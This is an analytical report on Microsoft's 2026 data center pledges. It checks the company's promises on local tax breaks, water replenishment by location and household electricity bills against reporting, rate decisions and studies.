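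The Upjohn study covers businesses in general, and data centers may respond more to tax because they buy so much equipment. A developer told Wisconsin Public Radio that no state has substantial data center investment without a sales tax exemption. Even if that is true, it doesn't prove that the exemptions attracted the investment, since so many states offer them. The developer's claim is also about state tax, not local abatements. Bridget Thorne, a commissioner in Fulton County, said Microsoft gave back its local tax breaks because Georgia's state incentives were "good enough for them".

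Local officials disagree about what would happen if they refused to grant tax breaks. Ryan Perry, the mayor of Trenton, Ohio, defended a 15-year abatement for a data center in July by saying that the business wouldn't come without one, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). The schools and city will together receive about $1.3 million a year during the agreement and $4.9 million a year afterward. If the data center would have come without the abatement, they will lose about $53 million over the 15 years.

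In St. Joseph County, Indiana, council member Randy Figg regrets voting for a tax abatement for Amazon's data centers. Economic development officials had indicated that Amazon would leave without it, which Figg now thinks was probably untrue. The abatement cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026, Indiana Public Media reported. Kokomo, also in Indiana, refused to offer Digital Realty an abatement, and the company accepted the terms. The city expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the project is complete in 2033.

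Kokomo's experience shows that a refusal can work, but companies now have fewer places to build and more demand to meet. Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, told Indiana Public Media that local officials didn't understand their bargaining power when data centers first arrived, and that they are now in the stronger position. A mayor might have had much less success a few years ago, and might have less again if demand for data centers falls. Microsoft's decision to continue in La Porte without its tax break is also limited evidence that refusals work, because it had already chosen the site.

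Good Jobs First considers the problem much wider than local abatements. In *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) argue that sales tax exemptions for data centers are endangering state budgets. On this view, Microsoft's promise not to seek property tax breaks addresses the less important issue.

The industry defends both kinds of tax break. Brian Anderson of DMA, a consultancy that helps companies obtain incentives, argues that if more companies followed Microsoft, they would choose rural counties with low taxes and stop considering cities that need the revenue. He also says that replacing servers every three to five years makes tax revenue rise and fall sharply, which negotiated payments can smooth out. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Georgia lawmakers that data centers provide a "massive stable property tax base", according to Bloomberg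 Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. For any one town, that claim contradicts Anderson's description of sharply changing revenue.

Anderson has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about volatility is sound. La Porte has exchanged a predictable PILOT for revenue that will depend on the value of Microsoft's servers. It can manage the volatility without granting an abatement by saving some of the money in good years.

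Microsoft cites Quincy, Washington, as an example of the benefits. It says county property tax revenue rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades, as it built more than 20 data centers there. According to its handout, Microsoft paid $26.4 million in property tax across Grant and Douglas counties in 2024. Even if all of that were new revenue for one county, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase. It is still a large contribution from one company, equal to 14.8% of all the property tax the two counties collected.

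Microsoft's promise has had some influence on other companies, but not enough to change their existing contracts. Google said this year that it wouldn't ask for tax breaks on a proposed project in Minnesota. Figg learned of the new deal in La Porte and joined three other council members in asking Amazon to reconsider its abatement in St. Joseph County, but Amazon declined.

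## Checking the promises on water and electricity bills

In the January 2026 plan that contains the tax promise, Microsoft also says that it will replenish more water than it uses and that its data centers won't raise other customers' power bills. The water promise is easier to check, because in July Microsoft published figures for each place where it owns data centers. Those figures cover FY25, which ended more than six months before the promise, so they show only the starting point. The promise about power bills is harder to check, because data centers can raise bills in some ways that neither Microsoft nor its utility controls.

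### Water use per kilowatt-hour and in total

Water usage effectiveness is the liters of water a data center uses in a year for cooling and humidity control, divided by the kilowatt-hours its computing equipment uses. A lower number is better.

Suppose the computers at Larch use 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and cooling them takes half a liter of water per kilowatt-hour, or 5 million liters in total. If Larch then halves the water used per kilowatt-hour but triples its computers' electricity use, it will take 7.5 million liters a year from the town, 50% more than before.

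The gain of almost 90% in Walsh's memo is an improvement in a rate of this kind. Priest and Solomon (2026), in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, report that the rate fell from 2.3 liters per kilowatt-hour in the early 2000s to 0.27 in 2025. It had already reached 0.49 by 2021, according to Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024), so about nine tenths of the drop came before the AI boom.

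The 25% improvement since 2022 that Microsoft gives in its July report is a better guide to recent progress. Microsoft aims for 40% by 2030. But it describes the 25% as a fall in liters of water per kilowatt-hour, while Priest and Solomon describe it as a fall in water withdrawn per megawatt. These measures could change by different amounts, so Microsoft should say which one the 2030 target uses.

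Microsoft's fact sheet gives total water use for the whole company.

| Billion liters | FY20 | FY24 | FY25 | Change since FY24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 6.8 | 11.6 | 13.3 | +14% |
| Discharged, mostly to local treatment plants | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 | +4% |
| Consumed, mainly by evaporation | 4.0 | 6.7 | 8.2 | +22% |

Microsoft's water withdrawals have nearly doubled since FY20. Half of the FY25 total came from areas with high or extremely high water stress, where people and ecosystems already struggle to get enough clean water.

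Microsoft expects its water use to keep growing. The Star's *Microsoft pledged to save water* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, reports that in 2025 the company expected its data centers to need 28 billion liters of water in 2030. After the Times asked about the forecast, Microsoft lowered it to 18 billion, citing water-saving methods and better information from leased sites. The new forecast leaves out more than $50 billion of data center deals that Microsoft signed in 2025.

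A rough calculation suggests that 18 billion liters is optimistic. If Microsoft meets its 40% target and its electricity use keeps growing by 7.2 million megawatt-hours a year, as in FY25, water withdrawals will reach about 21 billion liters in FY30. If electricity use grows by 24% a year instead, they will reach about 31 billion. The new cooling design could lower these figures, but only if Microsoft builds it widely.

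This is little water by national standards. Landon Marston of Virginia Tech calculated that data centers accounted for about 0.04% of US water use in 2024, compared with 37% for agriculture. But their use can still matter to a town with a small supply. Priscilla Johnson, Microsoft's director of water strategy until 2020, told the newspaper that water "took a back seat" to energy because it was too cheap to be a priority.

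### Replenishment by location

Replenishing water means paying for projects that save it or return it to nature. Microsoft funds sensors that find leaks in city pipes, for example, and restores wetlands that let rain soak into the ground. In FY25 these projects replenished 14.3 billion liters, more than double the 6.7 billion of the year before. Microsoft withdrew 13.3 billion liters in FY25, making it the first year in which the company replenished more than it withdrew.

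Microsoft also adopted a stricter test, comparing the water it replenishes with all the water it withdraws instead of only the water it consumes. But replenishment exceeded withdrawals by only about 8%, and Microsoft will have to restore more each year as withdrawals grow. Other organizations estimated the restored volumes for Microsoft, and Deloitte's review covered the withdrawals but not the replenishment.

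A global surplus doesn't help a town that supplies water to a data center if the water is restored somewhere else. In January Microsoft promised to restore water to "the same water districts" where its data centers use it. The table shows the American locations with the largest withdrawals, along with Cheyenne, Wyoming.

| Location, FY25 | Withdrawn (million liters) | Restored (million liters) |
|---|---|---|
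| Quincy, Washington | 1,292 | 833 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 981 | 2,675 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 420 | 922 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 362 | None yet |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 264 | 122 |
| Ashburn, Virginia | 239 | None yet |
| Chicago, Illinois | 204 | None yet |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 188 | 61 |

Microsoft lists 11 American locations. It restored more water than it withdrew in two of them, Phoenix and San Antonio, and restored some water, but less than it withdrew, in three. In the other six, including Boydton and Ashburn, its projects had not yet delivered any water, though Microsoft expects them to by fiscal year 2030. The January promise sets no deadlines for individual districts.

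Microsoft's record in Quincy is better than the table suggests. About 74% of the water it withdrew there was recycled or otherwise unfit for drinking, and much of that came from a reuse plant the company helped the city build. Microsoft restored more than twice as much water as it took from the drinkable supply.

Phoenix may be a worse case. The list covers only data centers that Microsoft owns, and its rows add up to about 36% of the company's withdrawals. According to the New York Times, Microsoft's 2025 forecast for Phoenix, which included leased sites, was 2.9 billion liters for 2026. That is more than Microsoft restored there in FY25. The company has since lowered its 2030 forecast for the area to 2 billion liters and says it no longer has 2026 estimates for any location.

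In its table, Microsoft counts water restored to local watersheds, but a watershed can be much larger than the district that supplies a town. Restoring a wetland upstream may help the river without adding to the town's supply for years, while repairing a leaking main helps the town's utility at once. To check the promise in a particular place, a resident would need to know which projects Microsoft is counting and where they are.

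Microsoft has largely kept one part of the promise, which was to publish water use and replenishment for each data center region in the United States. Six months later, it published these figures for the sites it owns. Adding the leased sites would be the most useful next step. More is missing outside the United States. The list includes no site in India, where Microsoft originally forecast that it would use 1.9 billion liters in the city of Pune in 2030. It has since cut that forecast to 237 million liters without explaining why.

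### Saving water by using more electricity

Many of Microsoft's data centers cool their servers with outside air and add water only when the air is warmer than about 85°F (29°C). As the water evaporates, it absorbs heat. Priest and Solomon say such data centers need water for less than 5% of the year in Dublin, about 10% in Virginia and up to 40% in Phoenix. In FY25 Microsoft withdrew about 75 times as much water per kilowatt-hour in Phoenix as in Dublin.

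The company's newest design pumps liquid through a closed loop. The liquid picks up heat at the chips and carries it to chillers outside the building, which release it into the air. The loop needs filling once, and after that cooling consumes no water, though kitchens and restrooms still do. Microsoft estimates that the design saves more than 125 million liters a year per data center. It based that on its global average, so the saving would be much larger in Phoenix and very small in Dublin.

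The chillers need electricity for cooling that evaporation provided with almost none. Microsoft expects only a "nominal" increase in its energy use, because newer chips can tolerate warmer liquid, which takes less power to cool. It hasn't published a figure for the increase.

Suppose Larch's computers use 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, and the closed loop adds 5% to that, or 500,000 kilowatt-hours. At 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity causes 200 tons of emissions a year. Many power plants also evaporate water. If Larch's supplier uses 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity takes 1 million liters a year.

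| Larch's climate | Water saved on site | Extra water at power plants | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry, 1 liter per kWh | 10 million liters | 1 million liters | 9 million liters |
| Mild, 0.1 liter per kWh | 1 million liters | 1 million liters | None |

The closed loop is therefore a good choice in a dry place such as Phoenix but saves less water in a mild one. Wind and solar power need almost no water, so they would remove most of the drawback, but Microsoft is also turning to gas. Steve Solomon, its vice president of data center engineering, said the company is for now focusing mainly on water used at the data center rather than water used to make its electricity, according to Axios' *Microsoft points to lower water use in AI era* (2026). Fengqi You, an engineering professor at Cornell University, told the New York Times that counting power generation would roughly triple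 a data center's water use.

The first effects on the company's accounts should appear over the next few years. Microsoft planned to pilot the design in Phoenix and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026 and to open more sites from late 2027. If power usage effectiveness (a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use) rises as water use falls, the company is using extra electricity to save water. Microsoft reports that its global average was 1.17 in FY25, up from 1.16.

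### How a data center can raise household bills

A regulated utility adds up what it costs to run its power plants and lines, including a return for its investors, and divides the total among groups of customers. Each group's share depends mainly on how much electricity it uses and how much it adds to demand in the busiest hours. A data center can change both the total and each group's share.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 million megawatt-hours a year, so it has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour on top of fuel costs. Larch then opens a data center that uses another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year.

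| Situation | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour for other customers |
|---|---|
| Before Larch arrives | $100 |
| Larch arrives and the utility has power to spare | $80 |
| The utility builds a plant costing $40 million a year, and everyone shares the cost | $112 |
| The utility builds the plant, and Larch pays for it | $100 |
| Everyone shares the cost, and then Larch leaves | $140 |

Data centers can lower bills, as in the second row, or raise them, as in the third. At the shared price of $112, Larch pays $28 million a year, which is $12 million less than the annual cost of the plant it made necessary. In the fifth row, Larch leaves the other customers to pay the whole cost of a plant they may not need. A special rate for very large customers is meant to produce the result in the fourth row, and a long contract is meant to prevent the one in the fifth.

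The same is largely true of new power lines. In some regions, customers also pay for power plants to be available when demand is highest. These **capacity prices** rise for everyone when demand grows faster than the supply of plants.

Microsoft's headline promise is that its data centers won't "increase your electricity prices". In the details, the company says it will ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it, including new plants and lines. Even if Microsoft does all of this, its data centers could still raise customers' prices. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

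#### The Wisconsin rate

Microsoft named Wisconsin and Wyoming as models. In Wisconsin, We Energies, the utility for Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data centers, proposed a new rate in March 2025, and Microsoft supported it. Mount Pleasant and another campus in Port Washington could double the utility's demand by 2030, and We Energies plans to spend $19.3 billion on new generation over five years, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State Regulators Change We Energies’ Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026).

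Microsoft wrote that the rate "protects residents". Two weeks later, Wisconsin Public Radio's *PSC Analysts Say We Energies’ Data Center Rates Pose Risks to Customers* (2026) reported that the state regulator's analysts disagreed. Under one option, a data center would pay 75% of a new plant's fixed costs. Other customers would pay the other 25% and all fuel costs, and would receive the income from selling the plant's power. The analysts objected that the costs are certain but the income depends on volatile prices.

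On April 24 the regulator approved the rate but rewrote much of it. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) and WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs* describe the changes.

| Term | We Energies' proposal | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | 500 megawatts or more | 100 megawatts or more |
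| Minimum contract | 10 years | 15 years |
| Data center's share of new plants | 75% or 100% | 100% |
| Charge for power lines | No minimum | Based on projected or actual use, whichever is higher |

Data center developers with a credit rating below A- must also provide financial guarantees, in case they go bankrupt before paying for their plants. Oracle, which is co-developing the Port Washington campus, could have to provide more than $100 million a year and has sued the regulator, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Wisconsin Regulators Refuse To Loosen Data Center Rules, Oracle Files Lawsuit* (2026).

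Microsoft welcomed the decision, and there is no evidence that it had wanted the 75% option for itself. But residents now have stronger protection than the proposal Microsoft held up as a model would have given them, thanks to the regulator and the groups that objected. Unlike Microsoft's promise, the rate applies to any customer above 100 megawatts, so a landlord that leases a large data center to Microsoft would also have to pay it.

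The main gap is power lines. Existing We Energies customers will probably pay $63 million by 2027 for lines that serve data centers, and nearly $100 million by 2028, one of the commissioners said in VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*. Federal rules bar the utility from billing a data center for transmission until it starts drawing power, and limit what a state can do about it. The minimum charge recovers the money faster once the data center opens, but it doesn't help customers of neighboring utilities who share the cost of the same lines. If Microsoft wants to keep the headline version of its promise in Wisconsin, it could offer to cover these early costs.

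Residential bills are still going up. The regulator later approved increases of 3.9% in 2027 and 3.5% in 2028, which total about $13 to $15 a month by the second year, according to Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate increase lower than requested*. The chair, Summer Strand, said that data centers had "exacerbated the situation" behind repeated increases. We Energies said the decision reflected a shared commitment not to shift any data center costs to other customers, FOX6's *We Energies rate hike approved by Wisconsin regulators* reported. In its application, the utility expected data centers to pay nearly $1.9 billion over the two years. Storms, old equipment and other things can also raise bills, so the increase doesn't prove that Microsoft has broken its promise. To settle this, the utility would have to show what the increase would have been without the data centers.

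#### The Wyoming rate

The older Wyoming arrangement dates from 2016, when Microsoft and Black Hills Energy, the utility in Cheyenne, created a rate that avoided the need for a new power plant. Microsoft builds backup generators for its data centers anyway. Brian Janous, then at Microsoft, told Utility Dive that the company proposed gas turbines that could also supply the utility at peak demand. The state's consumer advocate endorsed the plan because Microsoft would pay for the turbines, and other customers wouldn't have to keep paying for a plant built to last 40 years if Microsoft left after 10 or 15.

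The current terms, in Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service* (2024), are strict:

- The customer must have its own or contracted generating capacity equal to at least 115% of its peak demand.
- The utility charges that capacity, and any power lines it needs, directly to the customer.
- When the utility buys power for several groups at once, ordinary customers get the cheapest.
- A customer that wants to move to an ordinary rate must give four years' notice.

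The record so far is good. *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (Jean, 2026) reports that Black Hills has asked for only one increase in its base rates in a decade, though it adjusts bills separately for fuel and power costs. Nobody can say how much the rate contributed to this record, and the rate's main protection is untested because no large customer has yet left or cut back.

Much larger demand will soon test the arrangement. *Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration* (Schlachter, 2026) reports that the Cheyenne utility's peak demand is about 300 megawatts and that the utility expects another 600 by 2030. The individual contracts are confidential, so residents have to trust state regulators to check them. The arrangement protects bills but makes the climate goal somewhat harder to meet, since the backup plant burns gas.

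### Wholesale prices

Even a perfect rate has limits because, in much of the United States, utilities and retailers buy power on regional wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price they all pay.

Suppose buyers need 1,000 megawatt-hours in one hour, and the last plant to switch on charges $40 per megawatt-hour. Larch's demand for another 100 megawatt-hours requires a plant that charges $50, which raises the price for everyone to $50. Larch pays the full market price for its power, $5,000, but the other buyers' total cost still rises from $40,000 to $50,000.

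A study of Texas suggests that higher wholesale prices can add more to household electricity bills than the cost of new lines does. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced data center projects, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, 68% from wholesale prices and 32% from transmission charges. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $16 more, and $11 of that would remain even if data centers paid for every new line. The model assumes that developers build everything they have announced, which they rarely do, so the split between wholesale and transmission costs is more useful than the total increase.

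New supply is the best remedy. When new gas plants near the data centers are added to the same model, the increase falls to 0.92 cents. Microsoft says it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation on the Midwest's regional grid, more than double what it uses there. That could hold prices down only when those plants are running, and only if they open before the data centers do. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, warns that costs could shift to consumers because data centers take less time to build than power plants and lines.

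Microsoft can't undo this effect by paying a higher rate to its own utility, because the affected households may be customers of a different utility in another state. It could reduce the effect by using less electricity in the most expensive hours, or by waiting to open a data center until the new supply is ready. In its January plan, Microsoft promises to plan early with utilities, but it doesn't promise to do either of these things.

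### Studies of household bills so far

Most studies of past bills are reassuring. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that from 2015 to 2024, each 10% increase in data center capacity lowered average US residential prices by about 0.4%. Simply comparing states can't show this, because developers may choose places where power is already cheap and likely to stay cheap, so the study uses a statistical method that isolates the part of data center growth unrelated to local prices. EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from power companies, puts the reduction from doubling capacity at roughly 4% in a brief of the same title (2026).

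The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) reached a similar result for Virginia in *The Load Factor Effect* (2026). E3 recalculated Dominion Energy's 2023 rates as if the growth in data centers hadn't happened. Residential rates were higher without that growth in 98% of more than 2,000 scenarios, and in the middle scenario the growth saved the average customer $2 a month. CloudHQ, a data center company, paid for the study, which is a reason to look closely at its assumptions, but the saving is small enough to be plausible.

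Other results are less favorable. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reviews a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in retail rates after a county's first data center opened. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* cites a University of Southern California study of the part of local wholesale prices that comes from crowded power lines, which rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after an area's first data center opened. That is less than a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and it may not reach household bills in full.

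The favorable studies mostly cover years when many utilities had power to spare, as in the second row of Larch's table. Spreading the cost of existing plants over more customers lowers bills, but building new plants in a hurry can raise them. Results up to 2024 are therefore good evidence that data centers don't always raise bills, but weak evidence about how they will affect bills in 2027.

PJM, the regional grid that supplies Boydton, may already have passed that point. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no general link between growing demand and higher rates, except in PJM. E3 attributes about half of the rise in PJM's capacity prices between two recent auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to plant closures, rule changes and other causes.
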